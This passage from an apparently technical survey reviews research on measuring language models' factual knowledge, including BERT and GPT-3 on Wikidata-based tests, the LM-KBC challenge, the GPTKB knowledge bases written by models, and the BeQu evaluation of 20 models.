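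A knowledge base needs high precision, so Veseli and colleagues measured how many facts BERT could supply while staying 90% correct. For each property, a program sorts BERT's answers by probability and works down the list until precision falls below 90%. The score is the coverage reached at that point. These are the scores for ten of the properties:

| Property | LAMA | WD-KNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 68% | 61% |
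| Languages spoken | 33% | 26% |
| Official language | 37% | 25% |
| Headquarters | 52% | 4% |
| Developer | 64% | 4% |
| Manufacturer | 86% | 3% |
| Capital | 60% | 1% |
| Capital of | 81% | 0.6% |
| Place of birth | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Member of | 52% | 0.01% |

Scores for the three language properties stayed fairly high, but most of the other high scores fell sharply. Veseli and colleagues conclude that LAMA made BERT look much better at this task than it was.

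BERT scores lower on WD-KNOWN than on LAMA partly because of the obscure subjects, and partly because about 47% of the objects in WD-KNOWN are longer than one token, so BERT cannot produce them. Veseli and colleagues tried to get around this by training BERT further on other WD-KNOWN facts and adding up to 2,000 objects per property to its vocabulary. BERT's score for manufacturers rose from 3% to 15%, still far below its 86% on LAMA. The LAMA score was inflated, however, because many of LAMA's manufacturer questions contain the answer.

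### Rating answers that Wikidata lacks

WD-KNOWN contains only facts that Wikidata already has. To find out whether BERT could add new ones, Veseli and colleagues ran a second test on seven properties. For each property, they drew 10,000 subjects of a suitable type, such as people for native language, that had no value for it. They kept BERT's answer only if its probability was above the level at which BERT had been 90% correct on known facts.

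They then gave 50 of these answers per property to paid raters, who searched the web and had to supply a link as evidence. The raters labelled each answer "true", "plausible", "unknown", "implausible" or "false", and the first two counted as correct. The threshold was meant to give about 90% precision for every property, but BERT was right 90% of the time for citizenship, 82% for native language, languages spoken and headquarters, 76% for the language of a film, 62% for developers and 22% for manufacturers. Precision measured on facts already in Wikidata can therefore be a poor guide to precision on missing facts.

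Native language shows how a small sample turns into a large estimate. Wikidata had 264,778 statements for this property, and 7,871,085 people had none. BERT gave a sufficiently confident answer for 86% of the people sampled, and the raters accepted 82% of the answers they saw:

7,871,085 × 0.86 × 0.82 ≈ 5.55 million

This would multiply the number of native-language statements in Wikidata by more than 20. However, the 82% is based on only 50 answers, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The raters also found evidence for only 48% of the answers and called another 34% plausible. Counting only the answers with evidence reduces the estimate to about 3.2 million.

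Only 16% of the people in this sample had an English Wikipedia article, so BERT had probably read little or nothing about most of them. Veseli and colleagues explain BERT's success by the link between people's names and their languages. For example, BERT answered "English" for Marcus Adams, a player of Canadian football whose Wikipedia page never mentions a native language. Poerner and colleagues removed facts from LAMA that could be guessed in this way. The raters may have relied on the same clue when they called an answer plausible.

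Such guesses can still help editors. Veseli and colleagues estimate that having people check BERT's suggestions could cut the cost per fact from about $2 to $0.40.

### The estimate of 27 million facts

In *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, a second team led by Veseli (Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They estimated that it could add 27 million statements to Wikidata at 90% precision.

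GPT-3 reached that precision only after its low-confidence answers were discarded. When it answered every question, its precision on a sample of WD-KNOWN averaged 53%, and GPT-4's averaged 49%. For each property, the team sorted GPT-3's answers to questions with known answers by the probability of the first token and chose a cut-off above which 75% to 95% of the answers were correct. They then asked GPT-3 for values missing from Wikidata and discarded every answer below the cut-off. They could not do this with GPT-4 because OpenAI's service did not give access to its token probabilities.

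Raters checked 800 of the new answers, spread over 16 properties. The table gives the three properties with the most new statements and the three with the lowest precision.

| Property | Subjects without a value | Share with a confident answer | New statements | Rated correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a work | 24,990,161 | 73% | 18,242,817 | 92% |
| Languages spoken | 7,134,543 | 57% | 4,066,689 | 92% |
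| Native language | 7,871,085 | 49% | 3,856,831 | 82% |
| Country of origin | 135,196 | 49% | 66,246 | 30% |
| Owner | 416,437 | 6% | 24,986 | 24% |
| Capital | 973 | 11% | 107 | 14% |

The three language properties supply 96% of the 27 million statements, so they also determine the overall precision. If each of the 16 properties counted equally, precision would be 74%. Many of the language answers require no memory of the subject. For example, one question is about the language of a scientific article called "Architecture and secondary structure of an entire HIV-1 RNA genome", which can be inferred from the title.

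The 27 million also include about 2.7 million wrong answers, at 90% precision. The earlier estimate for BERT counted only correct answers. Counted the same way, GPT-3 could add about 3.2 million correct native-language statements, fewer than the 5.55 million for BERT, which had received extra training on that property.

GPT-3 did badly on capitals missing from Wikidata, although with the threshold it could supply 31% of the known ones at 90% precision. Only 973 subjects lacked a capital in Wikidata. Many were probably obscure, and some may have had no capital, in which case any answer would be wrong. Veseli and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 does well when a name suggests the answer, but that the task is otherwise still hard. They also point out that their method doesn't link answers to Wikidata items or supply references, both of which Wikidata needs.

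### Popular and obscure subjects

WD-KNOWN mixes well-known and obscure subjects without separating them. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a test that shows how much a subject's popularity matters. They made its roughly 14,000 questions from randomly drawn Wikidata triples for 16 properties, and measured popularity by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

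GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of those about the 4,000 least popular subjects. Two much smaller models, with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, scored 15% and 16% on the same 4,000 questions. Greater size helped mainly with popular subjects. However, accuracy was high on questions that ask which country something is in, whether or not the subject was popular. Mallen and colleagues think models often guess these answers from clues such as names.

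In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 18,171 questions to compare what language models know about popular and obscure entities. The facts come from DBpedia and from databases of films, books and academic work, not from Wikidata. They measured popularity by traffic, such as the number of votes for a film, or by the number of facts or publications recorded for an entity. They then sorted the entities of each type from most to least popular and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with about a third of the total popularity.

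The groups differ enormously in size. In the film database, 767 titles make up the head, 4,113 the torso and 7,536,482 the tail. The test has the same number of questions for each group. Sun and colleagues told the models to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence, which separates errors from abstentions. GPT-4 had the highest overall accuracy of the 16 models they tested:

| Group | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
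|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |

GPT-4 abstained more often on obscure entities, so its accuracy fell without a rise in wrong answers. Llama 2 gave more wrong answers in the tail (38.6%) than in the head (30.3%). GPT-4 sometimes confused an obscure entity with a famous one of the same name. When asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with that title, instead of Stuart Woods, the author listed in the answer key.

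GPT-4's overall accuracy of 31% depends on giving the three groups equal weight. On questions about films, it scored 59.3% in the head, 55.0% in the torso and 10.9% in the tail, which averages 41.7%. More than 98% of the films and people in the database belong to the tail. If each had the same chance of selection, GPT-4 would score about 11% with the same knowledge. Both figures are valid, but 41.7% better reflects the questions people are likely to ask, while 11% better reflects the contents of the database.

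The same model can score far higher on another test. *KGLens* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used Wikidata facts about 16 countries, the 30 NBA basketball teams and recent films. Its program deliberately looks for facts that a model is likely to get wrong, but for about 80% of the facts, GPT-4 answered correctly more than half the time. The subjects were mostly well known, and many of the questions could be answered with "yes" or "no", so guessing would often succeed.

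GPT-3 and GPT-4 are old models, so their scores do not indicate what current models know. The comparisons between groups are still useful because they show how much a score can depend on which subjects are chosen.

### The LM-KBC challenge

More recent results come from LM-KBC, a yearly competition in building small knowledge bases from language models. Singhania, Nguyen and Razniewski (2022) started it as a more realistic test than LAMA. A system receives a subject and a property and has to return the complete list of values, which may be empty. For instance, Microsoft has no parent company, so the correct answer is an empty list.

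The 2023 edition required answers in the form of Wikidata identifiers, because names such as "Athens" are ambiguous. *LM-KBC 2023* (Kalo, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small version of GPT-3 reached an F1 of 6.1% when it wrote the identifiers itself, and 21.8% when it wrote names and a program looked them up in Wikidata. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that models cannot be expected to memorise identifiers.

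*Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (Zhang, Reklos and colleagues, 2023), which won the open track, also used names as an intermediate step. The system prompts GPT-4 for the values and searches Wikidata's labels and aliases for matching items. The first match may be wrong. For a chemical compound, "mercury" should lead to the element, not the planet. Zhang and colleagues corrected such errors with fixed rules, keywords in the items' descriptions, or by prompting the model to choose between the descriptions. In one setting, these corrections raised GPT-4's F1 from 63.2% to 66.1%.

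The system's final score was 70.1%, with results ranging from 100% for Nobel Prizes to 32.8% for employers. The Nobel question was much easier because the prompt listed all five prizes, while an employer could be any organisation. The system also gave GPT-4 text from Wikipedia for some properties, so the score does not measure parametric knowledge alone. Some answers were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. For the parent company of Ferrari S.p.A., GPT-4 correctly answered "Exor", but Wikidata still had the outdated value "Ferrari N.V.".

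Later editions changed the rules, and the scores changed with them:

| Year | Models allowed | Extra training and outside texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, open track | Any | Allowed | 70.1% |
| 2024 | Up to 10 billion parameters | Allowed | 92.3% |
| 2025 | Only Qwen3-8B | Banned | 44.4% |
| 2026 | Up to 32 billion parameters | Banned | 62% (REAP) |

The first three scores are each the highest of their year. The 2024 figure comes from the LM-KBC (2024) leaderboard. The score fell by more than half in 2025, when the organisers banned extra training and outside texts, required everyone to use the same small Chinese model and replaced some of the properties. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) also reports that about half of the subjects were popular and half belonged to the long tail. The best F1 for each property ranged from 89% for countries' land borders to 15%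 for venue capacity.

Scores also depend on how often the correct answer is an empty list. One system in 2025 scored 3% on areas and 0% on capacities, apparently because it seldom gave an answer. But it scored 52% on the city where a person died, close to the best result of 56%. Many people in the test were still alive or had no recorded city of death, so returning nothing was often correct.

For 2026, the workshop that now hosts the challenge dropped the requirement for identifiers and compares names instead (AKBC, 2026). *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) scored 62% with a model of 24 billion parameters. Its F1 was 95% on land borders, 77% on areas and 73% on stock exchanges. The best score was probably higher, because the workshop awarded the first three places to other systems (AKBC, *11th Workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction*, 2026).

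The best result for areas in 2025 was 32%. The larger model may explain much of the rise to 77%, but the organisers also corrected units in the answer key, and the 2026 rules accept any number within 5% of the reference.

### Entities without a Wikidata item

WD-KNOWN is a sample of Wikidata, so it leaves out every fact that Wikidata's editors have not entered. The test with human raters covers some of those facts, but only for subjects that already have a Wikidata item and for properties that the researchers chose in advance.

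A language model may hold facts about many entities that have no Wikidata item. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) took a random sample of 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base written by a language model, and found no Wikidata item for 36.8% of them. Wikidata cannot show which of these are real and which the model invented.

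## GPTKB, a knowledge base written by a language model

A test built from Wikidata can find only the facts its designers thought to ask about. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call this limit "availability bias", a term from psychology for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If researchers think to test only birthplaces and capitals, the model's score will be the same whether or not it also knows about people's hobbies.

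Hu and colleagues had a language model write out a knowledge base, GPTKB, and then checked samples of it. GPTKB includes about 84,000 statements about art styles and 24,000 about hobbies, two properties for which they found no equivalent in Wikidata. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) calls such a knowledge base an "epistemic twin", a large, human-readable approximation of the facts, or beliefs, in a model. Since many of the statements are false, "beliefs" is the safer word.

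Even without a researcher's list, a model's answers to an open prompt are selective. The first version of GPTKB lists "female" as a person's gender about 15,000 times and "male" about 8,000 times, but judging by first names, it includes more men than women (47% of the people have male names and 37% have female names). The model apparently mentions gender more often for women, so counting these statements doesn't reliably show whom it knows about.

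### From one entity to millions

GPTKB builds on LMCRAWL, a smaller system from *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023). LMCRAWL starts from one entity, such as Alan Turing, and prompts GPT-3 for properties that apply to it. It then prompts GPT-3 for the values of each property and repeats the process for any values that are themselves entities.

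To reduce errors, LMCRAWL lets GPT-3 answer "Don't know". The prompt includes questions that GPT-3 had previously got wrong, with "Don't know" as the answer. The program also tries several wordings of each property and keeps only values that at least two wordings produce. On 100 starting entities, these measures raised precision from 54.6% to 83.3% after one step and from 43.4% to 82.0% after two. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two steps, partly because of the cost and partly because errors can spread when the program asks about entities that GPT-3 has invented.

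GPTKB queries the model only once about each entity, which makes a much larger crawl affordable. The first version starts from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who proposed linking documents long before the web. The prompt asks GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for all the facts it knows about Bush, written as triples. It suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for obscure ones, because the number of facts hardly varied without this guidance. The prompt also tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

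The model then sorts the objects of these triples into named entities, such as MIT, and everything else, such as dates and descriptive phrases. In early trials without a good filter for named entities, the crawl drifted into translations and general vocabulary. Each new named entity becomes the subject of another prompt, and the process repeats. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing is two and Kyoto is three. Hu and colleagues stopped the crawl at the tenth layer. By then they had asked about 5.8 million entities and received facts about 2.9 million.

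Because the model answers each prompt separately, it often uses different names for the same thing. The first version had 788,000 property names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". A program merged each name into a more frequent one if their meanings were similar enough, which left 567,000. It did the same for classes, such as "film" and "company". It merged entries for people if they had the same birth date, their names were similar and 30% of their triples were identical. This can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy".

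Other kinds of entity did not get this treatment, so many duplicates remain. The river Elbe has five entries, including "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River". Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

### Munich the city and *Munich* the film

Merging similar names cannot help when two entities have the same name. For example, GPTKB can contain the triples (Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich) and (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich). The first refers to the city and the second to Steven Spielberg's 2005 film. If names serve as identifiers, both triples lead to the same entry. The program queries the model about "Munich" only once, and the model will probably describe the city. If it does, the knowledge base has no entry for the film and lists the city as one of the actor's notable works.

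GPTKB 2.0, which *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* presents, solves this problem much as Wikidata does. Each entity has an identifier, a name, a short description and a list of other names:

| Identifier | Name | Description | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| E21335 | Munich | Capital of the German state of Bavaria | München |
| E854833 | Munich | Historical drama thriller film from 2005 | none |

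Suppose the city already has an entry when the program processes the triple about Amalric. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows the model their descriptions and the new triple. A city is unlikely to be an actor's notable work, so the model should answer that none of them matches. If it does, it then writes a description of the new entity, using the triple as context.

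A second check compares this description with entities that have exactly the same name. This is necessary for names such as "Faculty of Law", which more than 300 entities share, too many for a list of five. If the model again finds no match, the film gets its own identifier. When the program later prompts the model for facts about the film, it includes the description so the model does not describe the city instead.

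The same steps can match different names for the same entity, such as "New York City" and "The Big Apple", but only if the first name is already in the knowledge base when the second arrives. If the program handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time, it could create two entries for the city. It therefore processes new names one at a time and handles a name in bulk only after it has come up often.

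Version 2.0 reduced 2,316,275 names to 1,592,185 entities and distinguishes 131,990 entities that share a name with another. In a comparison version that used names as identifiers, the eurozone had 365 members. In version 2.0 it has 30, still more than the actual 21, mainly because the model sometimes treats a country and its government as separate members.

The researchers also checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. The program was right to merge two mentions in 98 cases when the names matched and in 91 when they differed. It was also right to keep apart all 100 sampled pairs of entities that shared a name. Some mistakes are hard to spot without specialist knowledge. For instance, the program confused Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a 16th-century duke of Urbino, with a later woman of the same name who married Emperor Ferdinand II. The GPTKB website offers all the facts for download with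 their original wording, so other researchers can look for more errors like this.

### Three versions compared

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which came between these two versions, applies the original procedure to a stronger model. The table compares all three. The precision figures come from LLM judges that checked about 1,000 triples against search results.

| | Version 1 (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
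|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Entities found in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63.2% |

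The share of true statements tripled in two years, partly because of better models. While building version 1, Hu and colleagues compared three models on about 20,000 entities each. Web searches supported 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, and 78% from the larger GPT-4o.

The judging also changed. For the first two versions, the judge decided whether five search snippets supported the triple. For version 2.0, it could write its own search queries and also saw a description of the subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the judge did not see the descriptions, which is close to the 75.5% for version 1.5, whose entities have no descriptions. Much of the apparent improvement between the last two versions may therefore come from the descriptions. They do improve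 the knowledge base, because a reader also needs to know which Munich a triple is about. However, the model under test wrote them, and a judge that relies on them may be too lenient.

The choice of judge affects the measured share of false statements even more than the share of true ones. Three judges that rated triples from version 2.0 without descriptions found 76% to 84% of them true, but the share they rated false ranged from 1.4% to 19.9%. The 19.9% came from the judge that used fixed search queries, as the judges of the earlier versions did. The line between "plausible" and "false" also seems to have moved between versions 1 and 1.5. Version 1.5 has far more true statements than version 1, but also more than twice the share of implausible or false ones.

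Precision also depends on how many facts a model produces, because a model that produces only the most obvious facts can easily be more precise than one with much more knowledge. In a trial for version 2.0, 83.5% of the triples from GPT-5.1 were true, compared with 86.5% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model tested. But GPT-5.1 typically produced 47 facts about an entity, while GPT-5-nano produced only 8.

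The rising overlap with Wikidata is also hard to interpret, because entities close to the starting point tend to be well known and version 2.0 stopped early, after asking about only 1 million of its 1.6 million entities. In version 1, 78% of the entities in the first five layers were in Wikidata, compared with 37% of all entities. The 37% figure is uncertain, since another sample of 2,000 subjects gave about 30%. A full crawl is too expensive to repeat for every new model, and BeQu, a later method, compares many models on open prompts instead.

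### Real entities that Wikidata lacks

To find out which entities are real, the team behind version 2.0 searched the web for the 36.8% of their sample that had no Wikidata item. They confirmed that 90.5% exist and judged another 4.9% plausible. They found no evidence for the remaining 4.6%. If the sample is representative, GPTKB 2.0 contains more than half a million real entities that Wikidata lacks:

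1,592,185 × 0.368 × 0.905 ≈ 530,000

The true number is probably somewhat lower, because some entities still have duplicate entries. The estimate also shows only that the entities exist, not that the facts about them are correct.

The first version contained more invented entities. Web searches confirmed 74% of its entities and found no evidence for 17%. Entries for fictional characters were less reliable than those for real people, because the model often invented further names in a series, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

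### Errors and contradictions in version 1.5

Ghosh and colleagues carried out the most detailed audit of a GPTKB version. They found that 75% of the statements in version 1.5 were true, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They conclude that common benchmarks make models look more accurate than they are. But the two figures measure different things. MMLU questions have four answer options, so a model can get some right by guessing. To build GPTKB, the model has to state dozens of facts about each subject, and some subjects may be very obscure.

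To see what goes wrong, Ghosh and colleagues checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not confirm. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. For example, GPTKB lists William McKinley, a US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. In 9 triples, the subject was ambiguous, obscure or did not exist. The other 9 had a dubious property, often because the program had merged properties that do not belong together. In one, the television series *Connections* has the "method" tt0078588, its identifier in the film database IMDb. Errors of this last kind probably did not come from GPT-4.1.

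Because GPTKB contains so many statements, researchers can also check whether they are consistent with each other. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, but only 16% of the spouse statements in version 1.5 appear in both directions, as do 23% of the sibling statements. In version 1, about 8,000 of the 318,000 spouse statements (about 2.5%) appeared in both directions. Hu and colleagues link this to earlier research showing that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

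A statement could also be missing because the model left out a fact it could have produced. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by prompting GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the expected name in 9 cases, returned nothing in 13 and gave a wrong answer in the other 78, so omission explains few of the gaps. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry", but the test does not show that, because GPT-4.1 may correctly treat marriage as mutual and still be unable to name an obscure person's famous spouse. Some of the original statements may also have been false, leaving no correct counterpart to find.

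Other contradictions come from shared names. Alexander Hamilton in the musical *Hamilton* has a wife, Eliza, but when the program prompted GPT-4.1 for facts about her, the output described the historical person. More than 4,000 statements about family members switch between fiction and reality in this way. These errors resemble the confusion over Munich, and the descriptions in version 2.0 should prevent many of them.

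The dates in GPTKB show roughly when a model's training data ends. Version 1.5 has 2.7 million statements with a date, and their number drops sharply around June 2024, the training cutoff that OpenAI gives for GPT-4.1. The knowledge base lists 232 deaths in 2024, fewer than 20 of them in June or later. In version 1 the drop comes after 2023, which also matches the cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. This method could be useful for models whose developers do not publish a cutoff, but it may give too early a date because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens.

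### Distance from the starting entity

Each step away from Vannevar Bush tends to lead to more obscure subjects. Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 triples from each layer of version 1.5 and found that the share of true statements stayed about the same, even as fewer of the entities had a Wikidata item. They take this as evidence that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into the long tail.

With only 100 triples, the figure for each layer could be off by 8 or 9 points, so a small decline might not show. The prompt may also hide a decline in knowledge, because it calls for an empty list when a subject is unknown to the model. If the model returns empty lists for most such subjects, its remaining statements can stay accurate while the number of subjects it can describe falls. In version 1, half of the entities produced no facts. LMCRAWL's results fit this explanation. Its precision fell by 11 points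 between the first and second steps without the "Don't know" option and the other safeguards, but by only 1 point with them.

In version 1, accuracy fell in deeper layers. Web searches confirmed 80% of the entities in the first five layers and about 70% in the tenth. They supported 38% of the triples in the first five layers, compared with 31% overall.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, found a much steeper decline. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles, again starting from Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. An LLM judge then compared up to ten claims from each sampled article with the Wikipedia page on the same subject, if there was one:

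| Steps from Bush | Articles checked | Supported | Contradicted | No evidence either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Precision hardly changes if the claims in the last column are excluded, going from 97.9% at the first step to 96.5% at the sixth. If they count as failures, it drops from 94% to 56%. Saeed and Razniewski prefer to exclude them. They argue that the model does not make more false claims about distant subjects, and that Wikipedia has too little information to confirm the true ones.

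The low share of contradicted claims only weakly supports this view. A short Wikipedia page on an obscure subject rarely contradicts anything, so an invented detail would usually be counted in the last column, along with true details that the page leaves out. The claim that accuracy does not fall with distance is therefore based on version 1.5 alone, and even there a small decline is possible.

### Whether repeated runs agree

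A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so part of a knowledge base it writes may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. It returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) repeated entire crawls, keeping each one small by limiting it to a single topic: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of German companies. They ran each crawl ten times with GPT-4.1-mini and identical settings. All 30 crawls ended by themselves when the model generated no new entities, which the full GPTKB crawls have never done. Crawls on the same topic produced knowledge bases of similar size, with an average of about 1,670 entities for Babylon.

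The contents differed much more than the sizes. Giordano and Razniewski measured exact overlap by dividing the number of entities that two runs share by the number that appear in either run:

exact overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They also counted the entities that had a close match in the other run, so that "Marduk Temple" could match "Temple of Marduk".

| Topic | Exact overlap | Entities with a close match |
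|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

An exact overlap of 0.33 means that two runs of equal size share about half of their entities. Allowing for close matches raises this only to 58.3%. Differences in wording therefore seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement, although Giordano and Razniewski describe the knowledge as "consistent but variably expressed". In one comparison, 1,060 entities from the first Babylon run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 had a close match. Many of the others were missing because the second run never reached an entity that led to them. The model may be able to answer questions about Tushratta, a king of Mitanni, but the program queries the model about him only if his name appears in an earlier answer.

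The amount of detail also varied. One run produced 14 triples about Hammurabi, and another produced 40, including those 14. A fact's absence from GPTKB is therefore weak evidence that the model does not know it.

Starting the Babylon crawl from a different entity or increasing the randomness of the model's answers had almost no effect. In both cases, about 57% to 58% of entities still had a close match. Changing the model lowered this share to 49.7%, and changing the language of the prompt lowered it to 21.8%. The Italian, German and French crawls had not finished after 96 hours, and neither had crawls with three other models. One of these models, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to a Babylonian name, and the program treated each longer version as a new entity.

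Different models also choose different subjects. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski collected about 120,000 articles from each of three models, starting each collection from Vannevar Bush. Only 7.3% of all subjects appeared in all three collections.

Repeated runs overlapped most on popular entities. For Babylon, the exact overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those without a Wikidata item. GPTKB was built mainly to find entities that a fixed test would miss, but these are also the ones that vary most between runs.

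Giordano and Razniewski got more stable results by keeping only the entities that appeared in each of three runs. The share with a close match rose from 58.3% to 75%, but each combined list had only 564 to 689 entities. They did not check whether the statements in these knowledge bases were true, and a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

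## BeQu, open questions checked against web documents

*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) presents BeQu, a cheaper way to compare models than building a knowledge base like GPTKB for each one. BeQu uses GPTKB's prompt to request all of a model's factual knowledge about an entity, but it takes the entities from a fixed list. A program then checks a sample of the model's statements against the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. The study of 20 models cost $705 in total.

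### Checking long answers claim by claim

BeQu builds on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had three systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so paid workers split each biography into short claims, each with one piece of information. Other workers looked up every claim in the English Wikipedia. A biography's score is its precision, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, but its score fell from about 80% for the people most often written about to 16% for the rarest.

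A claim counts as "supported" if a chosen source backs it, even if the claim is false. FActScore also ignores abstentions and does not measure coverage, so a model can raise its score by skipping obscure people or writing less. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies.

Measuring coverage requires a list of what a good answer should contain. One earlier method, described in *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), set only a target number of claims, the median that a group of models produced. A model's score therefore depends on the other models in the group. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the group moved F1 by more than 10 points for identical answers. Jafari and colleagues instead extract the expected facts from documents, and BeQu does the same.

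### Entities, reference triples and two checks

BeQu's main list has 10,000 entities, drawn at random from the titles of Wikipedia articles. An article qualifies if it has at least 2,000 characters and its Wikidata item has at least 10 statements. Pages that only list the meanings of an ambiguous name do not qualify. Meta's model Llama 4 Scout then rates each entity from 1 to 5 on how informative it is, how unambiguous its name is and how well it would serve as a test subject. Any rating below 3 excludes the entity. The list still includes many thinly documented entities, since 62% have fewer than 20 statements in Wikidata, but it leaves out the most thinly documented ones.

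For each entity, Llama 4 Scout also extracts triples from the Wikipedia article and from the short excerpts that a search engine returns with its results. In the main experiment, on 500 of the entities, this produced 45,312 reference triples, about 91 per entity, and five in six of them came from the search excerpts.

To measure precision, a program finds the ten passages most similar to a model's statement, and an LLM judge decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither ("neutral"). To measure coverage, the judge decides separately for each reference triple whether the model's full answer supports it.

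One of the entities is the Donald L. Conner House, a historic building in the United States. In a trial run, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction that Wikipedia lists. Claude Opus 4.6 produced only five triples and left out all three facts. GPT-5.4 named the wrong architect, Bruce Goff, and placed the house in the wrong town, so the judge marked those statements as contradicted.

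### Results for 20 models

Giordano and Razniewski tested the 20 models in September and October 2026, with five runs each. They ranked the models by F1, the same combination of precision and coverage that KAMEL uses. The table shows the two highest-ranked models, one from the middle of the ranking and the lowest-ranked.

| Model | F1 | Precision | Neutral | Contradicted | Coverage | Triples per entity |
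|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 34.9% | 45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2% | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 26.4% | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.0% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 24.6% | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.3% | 27.6% | 54.3% | 18.1% | 5.6% | 16 |

The highest precision of any model was 92.8%, but none covered more than 35% of the reference triples. Models with high precision often gave short answers. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest share of contradicted statements, 3.1%, but it produced only about 4 triples per entity and covered less than 10% of the reference triples. Across the 20 models, the number of triples per entity did not correlate significantly with F1.

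Larger models did better within each of the three families that Giordano and Razniewski compared. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 Mini scored 31.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.2%. Scores also rose with size across the three Gemma 3 models, which have 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and across Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of their models, so "larger" is an inference from names and prices for those two families.

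Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate while reasoning before they answer. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 varied by only about 3 points between low, medium and high effort. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 28.6% at low effort to 37.7% at medium and 43.8% at high. Its answers also grew from 11 triples per entity to 23, which raised coverage from 17.2% to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The extra reasoning seems to have led the model to write down more of the facts it already had, rather than given it new facts about obscure buildings.

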